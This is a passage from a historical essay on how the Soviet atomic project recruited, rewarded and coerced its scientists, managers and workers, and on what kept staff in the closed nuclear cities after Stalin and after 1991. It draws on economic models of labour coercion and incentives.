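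The Geology Ministry suffered more. In April 1949 the authorities accused it of "political and organisational errors" because it had not found rich, accessible uranium ores. The minister, I. I. Malyshev, and his first deputy lost their posts, and some senior officials and specialists faced criminal charges for supposedly sending prospectors to the wrong places on purpose. Even a good survey may miss ore, or there may be none to find, so these penalties were close to punishing people for bad luck. In December 1951 the government gave Stalin Prizes to geologists who had discovered new deposits.

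Артёмов thinks criminal cases against managers were the exception, and that the project's leaders used them mainly to frighten others. A threat was usually enough. In September 1949, weeks after the successful test, Beria went to the enrichment plant, which was still not producing uranium of the required quality. According to the memoirs of an official who supervised this work, he gave the managers three months and told them that otherwise they should start drying rusks, a Russian expression for getting ready for prison. By the end of 1950, a year later than Beria had demanded, the plant was producing more than its designers had planned. In the meantime, the project had given it every possible help with its technology. Артёмов gives the threat much of the credit, but the help may well have mattered more.

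Losing a competition could also end a manager's career. The project asked two large factories, one in Gorky and one in Leningrad, to design machines for the enrichment plant, and each had built 20 by the end of 1946. The Gorky machines were clearly better and filled the first part of the plant. The Leningrad factory replaced the heads of its design departments and won the contract for the second part. The director in Gorky, who was also the chief designer, then lost both posts. This was harsh, but it let the project punish an engineering failure without treating it as a crime.

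Ordinary employees went to court much more often than eminent scientists. In nine months of 1950, KB-11 disciplined 378 people, about a tenth of its staff, and sent 86 of them to court. Across the project, employees faced prosecution for departing from technical instructions as well as for breaking ordinary labour laws. Some who had served camp sentences for breaching technical instructions returned to the same site, where their colleagues could see what had happened to them.

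People did not have to commit an offence to be given the most dangerous work. At the reunion that Reed and Kramish attended, Liya Sokhina, a chemist who went to Chelyabinsk-40 straight from university in 1948, described collecting plutonium dust from the rafters after small explosions. The plant could not spare any, so she swept it into a bag with a broom, without a mask or gloves. She said that a typical radiation dose was 100 rad a year (roughly 100 rem, for gamma rays) and that many of her colleagues died in the 1950s. The leading scientists may have feared being shot if the test failed, but she and her colleagues were in danger even when everything went to plan. Sokhina was nevertheless proud of the work, which she called her duty.

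### The conference that never met

Physicists also had to worry about what the party would let them believe. Since the 1920s, critics had called relativity and quantum mechanics "idealist", which in Soviet philosophy meant treating the mind as more fundamental than matter. Relativity makes measurements of time and distance depend on the observer's motion. In quantum mechanics, a measurement can affect the result, and the theory often predicts only probabilities. The critics had few good arguments from physics, but they could reasonably say that these ideas did not fit easily with official materialism.

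In August 1948, Lysenko got genetics condemned with a speech that Stalin had personally edited, and physicists could expect to be next. Osservatorio Balcani e Caucaso's *Stalin, the big bang and quantum physics* describes plans by the Ministry of Higher Education and the Academy of Sciences for a national conference of physicists in 1949. The conference, with 600 people invited, was supposed to reject relativity and quantum mechanics for good. The theorists Yakov Frenkel and Moisei Markov were accused of spreading Western theories uncritically, and others were accused of "cosmopolitanism".

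The conference never took place. In the best-known explanation, Beria suggested purging physics of idealism, and Kurchatov answered that the design of the bomb rested on the two theories and that the country needed the bomb. Beria told Stalin, and the authorities called the conference off. Kowalski gives this account in a post to a physics mailing list, quoting the academician Kruglyakov, who had heard it from Igor Golovin, Kurchatov's deputy. Golovin was well placed to know, but Kowalski's version is at least third-hand. Senior physicists may also have negotiated a compromise with the party leadership, which had its own reasons not to damage a useful science.

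If Kurchatov did say this, he was right in general. Physicists need quantum mechanics to understand nuclei, and relativity to design the accelerators they use to study them. But a ban may not have delayed the first bomb by much, because the bomb followed an American design and by early 1949 its builders were mainly waiting for plutonium. A ban could have done more harm to the work of Sakharov and Tamm, who were developing an original hydrogen bomb. Beria distrusted physicists, but he could not judge any of this himself and had nobody else to ask.

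Vizgin (1999), in *The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism*, argues that physicists used the bomb effectively as a shield and saved their subject from the fate of genetics. He also thinks the physicists who had defended the theories before the war made it possible to start the atomic project.

Physics also survived a strong attack in the 1930s, before there was a bomb to protect it, which weakens the argument that the bomb saved it. The New York Review of Books suggests that physics had brave defenders, such as Frenkel, Ioffe and Tamm, and no ambitious charlatan like Lysenko. According to Pechenkin, chemistry also came through the post-war campaigns without great damage, although critics attacked quantum chemistry, which was probably of little use in producing plutonium. The bomb is still the most likely reason the authorities cancelled the 1949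 conference, since they had already shown with genetics that they were willing to wreck a science. But physics might have fared better than genetics even without the bomb.

Physics was not fully protected. Pechenkin thinks the campaigns did moral harm, encouraged conformism and narrowed the range of research. Some physicists also supported them. Among the participants he names Dmitry Blokhintsev, who became director of the atomic laboratory at Obninsk in 1950.

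### Protection as a reason to take part

A physicist who did not care about dachas could still have a reason to work on the bomb, because the state had to let physicists teach and use modern physics for as long as it needed them. In a passage quoted in The New York Review of Books, Holloway calls the physics community the closest thing to civil society under Stalin, and argues that the bomb helped to protect it as well as physics itself.

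But protecting physics was a weak reason for any one person to join. Cancelling the conference helped everyone who taught relativity, including people who had stayed out of the project, and one more theorist at Sarov would hardly have changed Stalin's mind. Kurchatov was an exception, because he could speak for the project. Vizgin's argument is about how physicists used this protection once they had it, and it does not show that many of them joined to secure it.

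Protection for oneself was a stronger reason, since people the project needed did receive it, and Landau said it was his own reason. Yet even the most useful people had enemies. Khariton told Holloway that he sat next to one of Beria's representatives at a banquet in the late 1940s at one of the nuclear plants in the Urals. After several toasts, the man said to him, "if only you knew how many letters I get about you", then told him not to worry, because he did not believe any of them.

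## After Stalin: who stayed when leaving became easier

The other Soviet leaders arrested Beria on 26 June 1953, and the government dissolved the Special Committee the same day. The new Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which was given a deliberately dull name, took over the nuclear industry. According to Artemov and Vodichev, the government soon abolished the posts of Beria's authorised representatives, who had been receiving letters about Khariton, and gave a political department inside the ministry a say in appointments. The industry's managers went on choosing people much as before.

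By 1957, though, refusing an order was less dangerous for the staff, and quitting an ordinary job had not been a crime since April 1956. If only fear and the law had kept people in the project, many of them should now have left.

### Permits and passes

In 1954 officials began letting people out of the closed cities without much paperwork, and in 1957 they introduced long-term passes. Gateway to Russia reports that at first residents could go out only once a week, and anyone who came back late could lose the pass for three months. Siddiqi cites a decree of 17 March 1954 that turned five atomic settlements, including Ozersk, into cities with proper names. Residents' identity papers still listed the nearest regional centre as their home.

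None of this gave anyone the right to move away for good. A family that left would lose its flat and its access to well-stocked shops, and it would still need official permission to live in Moscow. That people came back from their weekly trips is therefore weak evidence of what they would have done if they had been free to choose.

### Tamm, Zeldovich and the people who replaced them

Leading scientists had better prospects outside. Artemov and Vodichev write that when the ministry put less pressure on people to stay, prominent scientists were the first to leave. Some had lived at closed sites for years.

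Igor Tamm was one of the first to leave. He was 58 when the layer cake worked in August 1953, and he then returned to Moscow and to the fundamental physics he had given up. Zeldovich stayed until 1965, when he took a post in Moscow and became one of the world's leading cosmologists. Khariton never left, although Moscow institutes would surely have welcomed him. He stepped down as scientific director in 1992 but stayed in Sarov, where he died in 1996.

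These three cases suggest different reasons for staying. Tamm left when he finished the one job he had come to do, so the order and the fence probably mattered a lot in his case. Zeldovich stayed for eight years after the long-term passes came in. He may have been harder to spare, but the physics of the bomb was also still interesting in the 1950s. By 1965 designers were mostly refining weapons that already worked. Khariton ran the laboratory's scientific work, which he could not have done from anywhere else.

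The departures caused some difficulty, and the managers responded by promoting younger people faster and taking more graduates. Evgeny Avrorin, the Moscow University graduate whom the state had sent to KB-11 without asking him, was one of those who rose quickly. He moved to Chelyabinsk-70, the second weapons laboratory, which the government founded in the Urals in 1955. Its town is now called Snezhinsk.

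The ministry could manage without a few great theorists partly because it had been training their replacements since 1945. It might have suffered much more if Tamm, Zeldovich and Sakharov had all left in 1950, before there was a hydrogen bomb to refine.

### Sakharov's fifteen years of argument

Sakharov stayed for fifteen years after Stalin's death, and for much of that time he argued with the government about testing the weapons he was designing. In 1957 he began to calculate the effects of fallout. He concluded that each megaton exploded in the atmosphere would eventually claim about 10,000 victims, whom nobody could ever identify.

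In July 1961, at a meeting in the Kremlin, Sakharov passed Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, a note objecting to a new series of tests. Over lunch, Khrushchev told the guests that Sakharov should leave politics to the politicians. The tests went ahead, and Sakharov helped to design the largest bomb in the series, which yielded about 50 megatons. In 1962 he urged Efim Slavsky, by then the minister, to revive an American proposal to ban all tests except those underground. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed such a treaty the following year, though it is hard to tell how much his advice contributed.

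Nobody dismissed him for any of this. His position also gave him a reason to stay besides the cottage and the salary, because he could pass a note to Khrushchev and few Moscow professors could.

In 1968 Sakharov went outside official channels with a long essay, *Reflections on Progress, Peaceful Coexistence, and Intellectual Freedom*, which called for cooperation with the West and an end to censorship. Typed copies circulated among Soviet readers, and foreign newspapers printed it that July. Within weeks the ministry barred him from Sarov and from secret work. In 1969 he went back to FIAN, the institute he had wanted to stay at twenty years earlier.

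The authorities still restricted Sakharov's movements after he lost his job. In 1975 they refused to let him travel to Oslo to collect the Nobel Peace Prize, because he knew state secrets. In January 1980, after he condemned the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, they exiled him without trial to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners, where he stayed until December 1986.

Sakharov's friends suffered too. Boris Altshuler, Lev's son, had defended his dissertation at FIAN in January 1969 with Sakharov as an examiner. From 1982 to 1987 he had to work as a street cleaner because he had helped Sakharov and other dissidents.

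The government had tolerated Sakharov's opinions while he was useful and voiced them only within the system. By 1968 other people could do the weapons work.

### Months without pay

The collapse of the Soviet Union in December 1991 was a much harsher test of what held people in the closed cities. The cities lost most of their comforts, though most of the restrictions remained. *Nuclear Cities Face Uncertainty* (Widener, 2001) described ten fenced cities whose 760,000 residents often found the shops bare and relied on their gardens for food.

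Vladimir Nechai, a theoretical physicist and weapons designer who had directed the Snezhinsk laboratory for eight years, killed himself on 30 October 1996. Physics Today's *Suicide and Resignation at Russian Nuclear Weapons Labs Symbolizes Plight of Scientists* reported that many of his staff had not been paid since June. He had told the director of Los Alamos that he was using bank loans to pay them. His deputy, Vladislav Nikitin, said the laboratory had written to the president, the prime minister and parliament but received no reply. A colleague thought Nechai killed himself mainly because it pained him to face unpaid workers, but Reeves (1996), in *Bills drive top Russian scientist to suicide*, noted that neither Nikitin nor the investigators could say exactly why he did it. Avrorin took over as acting director.

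The director at Sarov, Vladimir Belugin, had resigned a few weeks earlier. His colleagues blamed ill health, though he had also complained that the laboratories were falling apart.

On 19 November 1998, 3,000 workers at Snezhinsk went on strike for a day over unpaid wages. They complained of "constant undernourishment" and of being unable to buy shoes for their children, according to PBS. Fifty years earlier, the German scientist Karl-Heinrich Riewe was sentenced to 25 years for a strike at Obninsk.

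In early 1997, according to Physics Today, the two weapons laboratories still had about 75 per cent of the staff they had employed in the 1980s, although weapons design was less than a fifth of their work.

### Paying weapons scientists to stay

Western governments feared that unpaid weapons scientists would sell their knowledge to countries such as Iran or North Korea. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Sweden therefore gave $140 million to the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in Moscow in 1994. It paid scientists for civilian research, such as work on reactor safety and pollution detectors, and it paid them directly rather than through the ministry or the laboratory directors. At Snezhinsk, it was paying 1,300 of the 5,000 scientists. Across the former Soviet Union, it reached about 15,000 of the 60,000 people who had worked on weapons of mass destruction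 and missiles.

In 1999 the centre was paying participants about $4,700 a year, nearly eight times a wage of $50 a month. Many people in the closed cities earned less than $50 a month. A scientist could get the money without giving up a flat, learning to work in English, or asking the security services for permission to emigrate.

The United States was less keen to let these people in. In 1992 Congress made up to 750 permanent visas available to Soviet weapons scientists and engineers, but the law had very little effect. Russian politicians accused Congress of trying to "open the floodgates", and some of its members worried about American weapons scientists who were losing their own jobs.

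The payments probably helped to keep people where they were at the worst moment. But three-quarters of the scientists at Snezhinsk did not receive them, and most of those scientists stayed too.

### Tikhonov's survey

The best figures on what these specialists wanted come from Tikhonov (2001), *Russia's Nuclear and Missile Complex*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Valentin Tikhonov, a Russian sociologist who specialised in migration, surveyed specialists in five closed nuclear cities, including Sarov and Snezhinsk, and at three missile enterprises. RFE/RL (2001) noted that he could enter areas still closed to Western scholars. He could also compare his results with those from his several studies of the closed cities during the 1990s.

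In the nuclear cities, he found that:

- more than 62 per cent of employees earned less than $50 a month
- 58 per cent of the experts had taken a second job because they needed the money
- 89 per cent said their living conditions had got worse since 1992
- 14 per cent would have liked to work outside Russia, and 6 per cent were interested in moving "any place at all".

The dollar figure makes people look somewhat poorer than they were. Tikhonov did his survey in 1999, soon after the rouble lost about three-quarters of its value against the dollar, but food and rent in Snezhinsk had not become four times as expensive in roubles. The evidence of second jobs and declining living conditions doesn't depend on the exchange rate, though.

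The answers on emigration are more surprising, because people became much less interested in leaving while their pay collapsed. In 1992, 46 per cent of those surveyed at nuclear weapons facilities wanted to work abroad. By 1999 the comparable figure was 9 per cent. (The 14 per cent above presumably comes from a different question or a wider group.)

Departures explain only a small part of this. About 1 per cent of the specialists went to work abroad each year, so even if all of them came from the 46 per cent who had wanted to leave in 1992, most of that group must still have been in Russia. Others, probably the more restless ones, had moved into private business. A likelier explanation is that many people in 1992 overestimated their prospects abroad. Few residents of closed cities had foreign contacts, and by 1999 they had seen how few of their colleagues found work abroad. The government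 had also begun to raise weapons scientists' pay. Some respondents may have been careful about what they told a stranger, but they had a similar reason to be careful in 1992.

Even in 1992, the best and most experienced nuclear weapons specialists were not interested in leaving. They had the most interesting work and the highest standing at home, and most of what they knew was of no use to a university.

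At the missile enterprises, 25 per cent wanted to emigrate and 21 per cent said they would work in another country's military complex. These towns were less isolated, and most had no fence. This may mean that isolation discouraged people from thinking about leaving, but missile engineers could also use their skills in civilian aerospace. The introduction to Tikhonov's report mentions only one known attempt by a large group to leave for a weapons programme. In 1992 officials took missile specialists from Miass, in the Urals, off a plane that was about to leave Moscow for North Korea. One survey respondent in the nuclear cities said that "the main thing is that I should be paid money", reasoning that the work would not be robbery or killing.

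### Who was actually free to go

The law kept some people in place even if they wanted to leave. Under a 1993 law on state secrets, weapons specialists signed contracts giving up the right to travel abroad, usually until five years after their last contact with highly classified information, and the state could extend this period. In theory they could move freely inside Russia, but Vladislav Mokhov, a senior weapons physicist at Sarov, said in 1996 that the authorities would not let him leave the town. He said that if they had a choice, "most of us theoreticians would go to Moscow."

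Mokhov's remark is a strong reason not to take the low rate of departures as proof of contentment. The theorists were the most likely to find other work, yet at least some of them stayed because they had to.

The rules on foreign travel were less strict in practice. Between June 1994 and June 1995, a government commission heard 198 appeals from people who had been refused permission to go abroad and rejected only 16. But people with no chance of success may not have appealed, and those who knew the most were probably the least likely to succeed.

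For technicians and engineers, practical obstacles may have mattered more than the law. The Russian private sector had few jobs for plutonium specialists, and anyone who left a closed city had to find housing elsewhere after inflation had wiped out their savings.

### Why people wanted to keep the fence

Russia published its list of closed cities in 1992 and later opened some of them, but the ten nuclear cities kept their fences, and many residents seem to have been glad. The fences had once restricted the residents themselves, but by the 1990s most could come and go freely, and the fences mainly kept strangers out.

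Residents often gave crime as the reason, and crime was a real fear in Russia then. It is less clear that the fence kept crime low. The National Academies' *Swords into Market Shares* (2000), which draws on a two-year study of three nuclear cities, reports that street crime had fallen in a small nuclear city in the Urals with open borders while crime was rampant elsewhere in the region. A stable town where most people work for one employer may be safe even without a fence.

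Closed status also brought money from the federal budget, which a town with unpaid workers could hardly afford to lose, and it protected some local businesses. Dmitry Chorich, who supplied restaurants in Sarov, told Russian Life in 2020 that he had little competition and could raise his prices without much consequence. But closed status raised costs for Roman Aleinik, who ran a bookshop there. His supplier could not drive into town, so he had to hire a second lorry at the checkpoint and pay for every delivery twice.

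By then, the people who hated living behind a fence had also had more chances to leave. Those who stayed were more likely not to mind it, or to have grown up there and found it normal.

### Sarov in the 2020s

Sarov is still a "closed administrative-territorial entity", a legal category Russia created in 1992. Russia had 38 of these in 2021, including the ten nuclear cities. Even Russians need a permit and a good reason to enter.

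The restrictions on residents now depend mostly on their jobs. People without access to secrets can take holidays abroad, but staff of the weapons centre cannot, nor may they take a telephone to work or tell their families what they do there. Only immediate family can normally visit, and residents must apply to the FSB, the KGB's successor, three months in advance. Vladimir Cherkasov, a local photographer, said he did not know why the authorities let his daughter in but refused her husband and son.

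The work can still be lethal. In August 2019 five scientists from Sarov died in an accident at a naval test range in the north. Western experts suspected that the accident involved a nuclear-powered cruise missile.

The state has gone back to attracting people with good pay. Decrees in 2000 raised nuclear weapons specialists' salaries to roughly two or three times the national average. Another decree that year exempted hundreds of young scientists and engineers from military service for as long as they worked full-time in the weapons complex. The exemption was very valuable because hazing in the Russian army was so brutal, and it has presumably become more valuable since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The ministry took on 1,500 young specialists in 1999 and more than 2,100 in each of the next two years.

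Most of the weapons centre's staff now come from Sarov's own physics institute, which sends recruiters to nearby towns and villages. Ilya Farin, who is from one of those towns, was not assigned to Sarov. He chose the institute because it was prestigious, fairly close to home, and likely to lead to a research job. He found it a bit odd at first to live behind barbed wire, but after six years he no longer noticed. This is one person's account, given to a magazine from a town where people are careful about what they say, but his reasons are ordinary and believable.

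The wider nuclear industry is nevertheless short of people. www1.ru's *Russia's Nuclear Shield Overwhelmed by Staffing Shortages* (2024) reported that Rosatom, the state corporation that runs the industry, needed twice as many young employees as Russian universities were producing, and had to hire 57,000 graduates of universities and technical colleges by 2030. Universities blamed a lack of good physics and mathematics teachers in schools. They also proposed building campuses inside the closed cities so that graduates would not be tempted to move away, a choice that students at the closed settlements' technical schools did not have in the late 1940s.

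Prosecutions may make recruitment harder. Since 2022 Russian courts have convicted several specialists in hypersonic flight of treason. Two of them, Anatoly Maslov and Alexander Shiplyuk, worked at the same institute in Novosibirsk, which is not a closed city, and in 2024 they were sentenced to 14 and 15 years. Their colleagues had written an open letter saying that the institute had checked the accused scientists' papers and lectures and found nothing secret in them, and that the best students were already refusing to work there. A scientist at Sarov, who needs permission to publish or travel, is less likely to break secrecy rules by accident, but the cases still give students a reason to avoid any work close to weapons.

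### What became of the science cities

The closed nuclear cities belonged to a larger group of Soviet "science cities", which the state had filled with research institutes, mostly for military purposes. Economists have used these cities to study whether a government can create a lasting centre of research by putting scientists in a particular place. CEPR's *Long-run effects of R&D place-based policies* explains that such a policy may do as much harm as good if the benefits disappear when the government stops paying.

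*The Long-Run Effects of R&D Place-Based Policies* (Schweiger, Stepanov and Zacchia, 2022) compares each science city with places that were similar when the state founded it and had been developing in a similar way beforehand. A comparison with the average Russian town would not be enough, since the state might have chosen places that were going to do well anyway. The matched comparison is more credible because officials chose the sites largely for military and strategic reasons, as they did at Sarov, and not for their economic prospects.

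The science cities today outperform the matched towns on every main measure. They are more innovative and productive, have more highly skilled workers and pay them better. The state cut its support for research massively after 1991, and Schweiger and colleagues also rule out differences in how science cities use public money as an explanation. They think the original advantage persisted and that skilled people became more productive by working near each other. Matching cannot remove every hidden difference, such as a good railway line that mattered to military planners in 1950 and to software companies in 2010, but the result is fairly convincing.

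The study also suggests another reason people stayed in the 1990s. An engineer in a town full of engineers had colleagues to start a business with and good schools for the children, and would have lost both by moving somewhere cheaper or freer. But the study covers science cities in general, many of which were never fenced. In Sarov, where outside investors need a permit to visit, it has been harder to make a living from these advantages. Yuri Yudin, a former weapons scientist who ran a civilian science centre there, told Metro that the town had specialists in mathematics and computers but no entrepreneurs, and that nobody cared about marketing.

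## What the Soviet cases show about reward, belief and force

The people who stayed after Stalin's death had come to the project by very different routes, and the state had treated them very differently. The table compares the main groups up to 1953. Each group was more varied than one row can show, and the last column is a rough judgement.

| Group | How recruited | Freedom to refuse | Main rewards | Main threats | Type of work | Quality of result |
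|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior weapons scientists | Persuasion, then an order | Some, unless essential | Prizes, housing, interesting physics | Blame for a failed test | Bomb design | High, with original ideas |
| Landau | Assigned calculations | None that he thought safe | Protection, a prize | Return to prison | Set problems in theory | Good, but no known weapon proposals |
| Managers | Transfer order | Little | Rank, prizes | Dismissal, trial | Building and running plants | Fast, with great harm to health |
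| Graduates | Assigned by the state | Little | Good pay, early promotion | Prosecution for leaving | Research and engineering | Good enough to replace their elders |
| German specialists | Invitation, trickery or capture | Little after arrival | Pay, food parcels, prizes | A longer stay, the camps | Uranium metal, isotope separation | Very useful on metal, mixed elsewhere |
| Imprisoned scientists | Taken from camps | Almost none | Food, a laboratory, hope of release | Return to a camp | Mostly radiation biology and chemistry | Modest, on minor tasks |
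| Plutonium operators | Whole school classes | Little | Pay, better food | Prosecution | Chemical processing | Enough plutonium, thousands ill |
| Convict builders | Sent by the MVD | None | Extra food, shorter sentences | Hunger, punishment | Construction | Good at digging, poor at complex work |

On the whole, the groups that the state treated worst also produced the least impressive work. But the state gave cottages to people it already thought brilliant and sent convicts to do work it thought anyone could do, so the groups would differ somewhat in the last column even if treatment had no effect. Comparing groups who did the same work, or following one person through different treatment, is more informative.

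### Melnikova on inner motivation

Melnikova separates outside pressures, such as bonuses and penalties, from inner motivation. Artemov and Vodichev report her conclusion that inner motivation mattered no less than coercion, and that historians often distort the picture by concentrating on one side.

She uses "inner motivation" broadly, to include pride and the belief that the work mattered for the country's fate, but also the wish to live well, have a career and rise in society. So she is arguing that people wanted things the project could give them and that its rewards worked by appealing to those wants, not that patriotism mattered as much as fear.

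The project's managers apparently agreed with her, since they preferred willing recruits. They also preferred young people, who were easier to interest in promotion and better pay.

Even junior researchers could be paid very well. Boris Litvinov, later a chief designer of nuclear warheads, first came to KB-11 on a student placement and received 1,000 roubles a month plus a 75 per cent supplement. According to Artyomov, this was the minimum for research staff and almost three times the average Soviet wage. The 15 to 20 per cent supplement paid to workers in closed towns is therefore a poor guide to what researchers at KB-11 earned.

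Other accounts, such as Slavsky's memory of the noose and the story of Beria's list, put more weight on fear. Артёмов agrees that threats worked, but he explains why they could not be enough. Leaders who run a project by direct orders can concentrate people and materials wherever they like, but they cannot tell how much a laboratory really needs or how much more it could do. Its staff can make their own work easier by lowering the requirements and giving their superiors false information, and even very close supervision doesn't solve this. Advanced production also requires some initiative and responsibility from ordinary workers, which Артёмов thinks people struggled to develop under arbitrary bosses.

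The sources are biased, some toward enthusiasm and others toward fear. Most memoirs come from people who did well in the project. Historians and nuclear industry experts jointly wrote many of the standard histories of the Urals sites. This makes those histories more reliable on technical matters, but the industry has an interest in a story of patriotic enthusiasm. Dissidents had reasons to stress fear, and so did some loyal veterans, because stories of narrowly escaping execution made them sound important.

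Nobody can really test whether inner motivation mattered "no less" than coercion, because nobody has measured either and almost everyone experienced both. But we can ask whether people motivated by little except fear did worse at the same work.

The best evidence on force comes from the builders. Артёмов writes that more than half of them were at first unfree workers, including convicts, deportees and prisoners of war. They coped well with digging foundations, laying roads and felling timber, but problems began when managers moved prisoners to more complex construction. The project's leaders decided to replace them with military builders, who were more disciplined and better motivated.

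Many of those soldiers were not much freer than the prisoners, and there is no obvious reason to think they were better trained. This suggests motivation made a difference. But the soldiers were probably healthier, and the leaders also had security reasons for preferring them.

### What force can buy

Economists have studied when it pays an employer to use force. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, treat it mainly as a way of making people accept jobs they would otherwise turn down. In simplified form, a worker in their model accepts a job if:

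**expected pay − cost of effort ≥ outside option − threatened harm**

The cost of effort is the pay a worker would need to make up for the work itself. The threatened harm is what the employer can do to someone who refuses.

These numbers are invented for illustration. A builder's best alternative is worth 100 roubles a month to him, and the job on offer costs him 30 in effort, so a free employer has to pay him 130. An employer who can do him 60 roubles' worth of harm for refusing needs to pay only 70, because the builder is left with 40 whether he accepts (70 − 30) or refuses (100 − 60). If guards and fences cost the employer 20, he gains 40 compared with free hiring and the builder loses 60, which leaves them 20 worse off together.

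In the full model, the employer pays the worker when the work succeeds and can punish him when it fails. The threat of 60 lets the employer cut the payment for each success by 60. This saves an average of 54 if the worker succeeds nine times out of ten, but only 30 if he succeeds half the time. Force is therefore worth more to an employer who wants a lot of effort. Acemoglu and Wolitzky conclude that coercion makes people work harder but always reduces the total welfare of workers and employers.

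Unlike the employers in this model, the Soviet state could choose what other jobs its workers could get, because it owned those jobs. The party organiser who threatened Gladyshev with dismissal was therefore also lowering his outside option.

Landau behaved much as the model predicts, since he refused further work once the threat had shrunk and no reward made up for it.

The million-rouble prizes are harder to explain, because a state that could threaten people so effectively should have been able to pay them very little. In the model, coerced workers can still earn a lot, since an employer may reward success generously to get more effort. But Kurchatov could hardly have left, and he doesn't seem to have needed a million roubles to work hard. The government was probably trying to buy good ideas and judgement, which it could not simply order people to produce.

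Acemoglu and Wolitzky also argue that workers who expect to be coerced have a reason to avoid skills that would make them more useful to their employer, and to learn skills they could use elsewhere. This may be why coercion is common in hard, unskilled work and rare in work that needs specialised skills or great care.

The German prisoners of war had this problem, since being too useful could delay their return home. Soviet students did not behave this way, and thousands of them spent five or six years learning skills with little use outside the nuclear industry. But the project generally treated people better the more useful they were, and a student who became a good radiochemist could expect a more comfortable life than most Soviet citizens.

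### What rewards leave out

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, look at jobs with several parts, some of which are hard to measure. In one of their examples, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores may drill them in what the test covers and neglect their curiosity, writing and ability to think for themselves. Similarly, factory workers paid by the piece may turn out poor goods or ruin the machines.

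In the model, attention is limited, so a stronger reward for one part of the job draws effort away from the others. An employer who cares about the unmeasured parts may do best to pay a fixed wage, even if one part is easy to measure. The employer can also restrict what else workers do. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that these restrictions should be tightest where the work is hardest to measure.

Convict construction fits the model well, because prisoners earned rewards by beating a work norm. Cubic metres of earth are easy to count, and a hole dug in a hurry is usually good enough, but a hurried weld may look fine and leak a year later. The reward that worked for digging therefore encouraged bad welding. Poor skills and exhaustion would have had a similar effect, so the failures on complex work do not prove that the reward was to blame.

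At Chelyabinsk-40, managers could weigh the plutonium but barely knew what doses the workers were receiving, and the rewards and threats they faced themselves depended on output. This fits the model only in part, because the model is about neglect that the employer does not want, and the project's leaders had knowingly accepted the danger when they chose how to empty the reactor in 1949. The workers' health suffered partly because it was hard to measure and partly because the people in charge cared more about plutonium.

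Weapon theory has the same problem in another form, since nobody could tell whether Landau was keeping ideas to himself. A bigger reward for his calculations would not have helped, and might have left him less time to think about anything else.

The project's methods at Sarov were better suited to the problem. The closed city limited what else the theorists could do with their time, which is the right policy in the model when work is hard to measure. Ginzburg, who stayed in Moscow, spent much of his time on other physics. The largest prizes went to complete results, such as a tested bomb, so nobody could win one by doing only the measurable part of the job. But confinement could not make anyone think about bombs, and Sakharov thought of the layer cake design before he lived in the closed city.

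### Other reasons the project succeeded

A good staffing system was only one of the project's advantages. Zhang's *The role of intelligence in the creation of the first samples* treats foreign knowledge as no less essential than government support and the scientists' own efforts. That is reasonable for the copied bomb of 1949, but much less convincing for the hydrogen bomb, which Soviet physicists had to design themselves. The hydrogen bomb is therefore better evidence that the project had recruited the right people.

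The project also had first claim on almost everything. According to Artemov's *Nuclear Project in the National Economic Planning System*, builders could start on a plant before anyone had approved the design or the budget, the State Bank opened a special line of credit that the treasury later repaid, and suppliers had to meet the project's requests as they arrived, even if this wrecked their own plans. In October 1949 the government set a target of 153 bombs by the end of 1954, and by then the country had about 150. Soviet plans seldom came so close to being met. Artemov adds that this way of working disrupted the rest of the economy.

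The state's power over employees became much more useful to the atomic project once the project had priority. The law hardly changed after Hiroshima, but employers who had kept their workers in 1943 now found it much harder to do so, because Stalin wanted the bomb more than their factories' output.

The project was smaller in money terms than this suggests. Артёмов puts its share of national investment at 3 per cent in 1946–50 and 4 per cent in 1951–55, though these figures leave out what other ministries spent on supplying it. He also cites rough estimates that the American programme of 1941–50 and the Soviet one of 1945–53 cost about the same, and argues from this that a command economy could sometimes be efficient. But the Soviet accounts must have understated the real cost, since prisoners worked for little or nothing and the accounts left out the damage to people's health.

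Competition helped too. The atomic project often gave two organisations the same task, although Soviet officials usually condemned duplication as waste. Between 1946 and 1952 the two rival factories designed more than 40 diffusion machines, 17 of which went into production. The government also built a plant to enrich uranium with magnets, but handed the site to a bomb factory after finding that diffusion was much more efficient. The official reason for founding the second weapons laboratory was to let design work continue if war broke out, but the designers thought its main purpose was to keep the first laboratory, KB-11, from becoming complacent.

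Finally, the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 showed everyone that an atomic bomb would work. This removed the leadership's doubts and led Stalin to give the project priority, which let it take the people it needed. These causes depended on each other, so assigning each a percentage of the success makes little sense.

The atomic project alone also cannot show whether force was necessary, because it succeeded with stolen designs, unlimited supplies, high pay, patriotism and fear all present at once. The United States had built its bomb first, without convict labour or a law against quitting. Britain started a diffusion plant in 1956 and France in 1967, also without prison camps. Both were slower than the Soviet Union, but they spent less and may have been in less of a hurry. Other Soviet programmes are a better comparison because they drew on the same society and often the same officials.

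### The missile ring around Moscow

In August 1950, Stalin ordered a system of radar-guided missiles, code-named Berkut ("golden eagle"), to defend Moscow against bombers. Zaloga, in *Defending the Kremlin*, calls it one of the most expensive weapons programmes of the early Cold War, and the Soviet Union's most expensive after the bomb. It had its own Main Directorate of the government, which Beria controlled. His son Sergey was one of the heads of the main design bureau.

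The bureau used familiar staffing methods. *Moscow's Air-Defense Network*, a page on an aviation history forum and not a strong source, reports that Beria ordered other institutes to give up specialists to the bureau. The bureau also had a division of imprisoned German and Soviet specialists. The security colonel who supervised them was formally the bureau's deputy director but reported to Beria.

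The programme moved fast, launching its first test missile within a year and shooting down a bomber in a full test in May 1953. The builders put 56 launch sites in two rings around the city. American intelligence estimated that the sites and roads used as much concrete as the Soviet Union produced in a year. By 1959 factories had made about 32,000 missiles.

The system was nevertheless poorly suited to the war it might have had to fight. Stalin had asked for a defence against raids by 1,000 bombers at once, like those on German cities, but a few aircraft with atomic bombs could now do the same damage. The designers spread the sites evenly around Moscow, although an attack would most likely come from the north and west. The missiles could not hit supersonic aircraft, and the bunkers and radars were hard to improve. The government decided not to build a copy for Leningrad.

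Some of this was bad luck, since the comparable American missile, Nike Ajax, also became obsolete quickly. But the extra compulsion did not produce an earlier defence. The first Nike battalion was in service near Washington in December 1953, while the Soviet force was not declared operational until August 1957.

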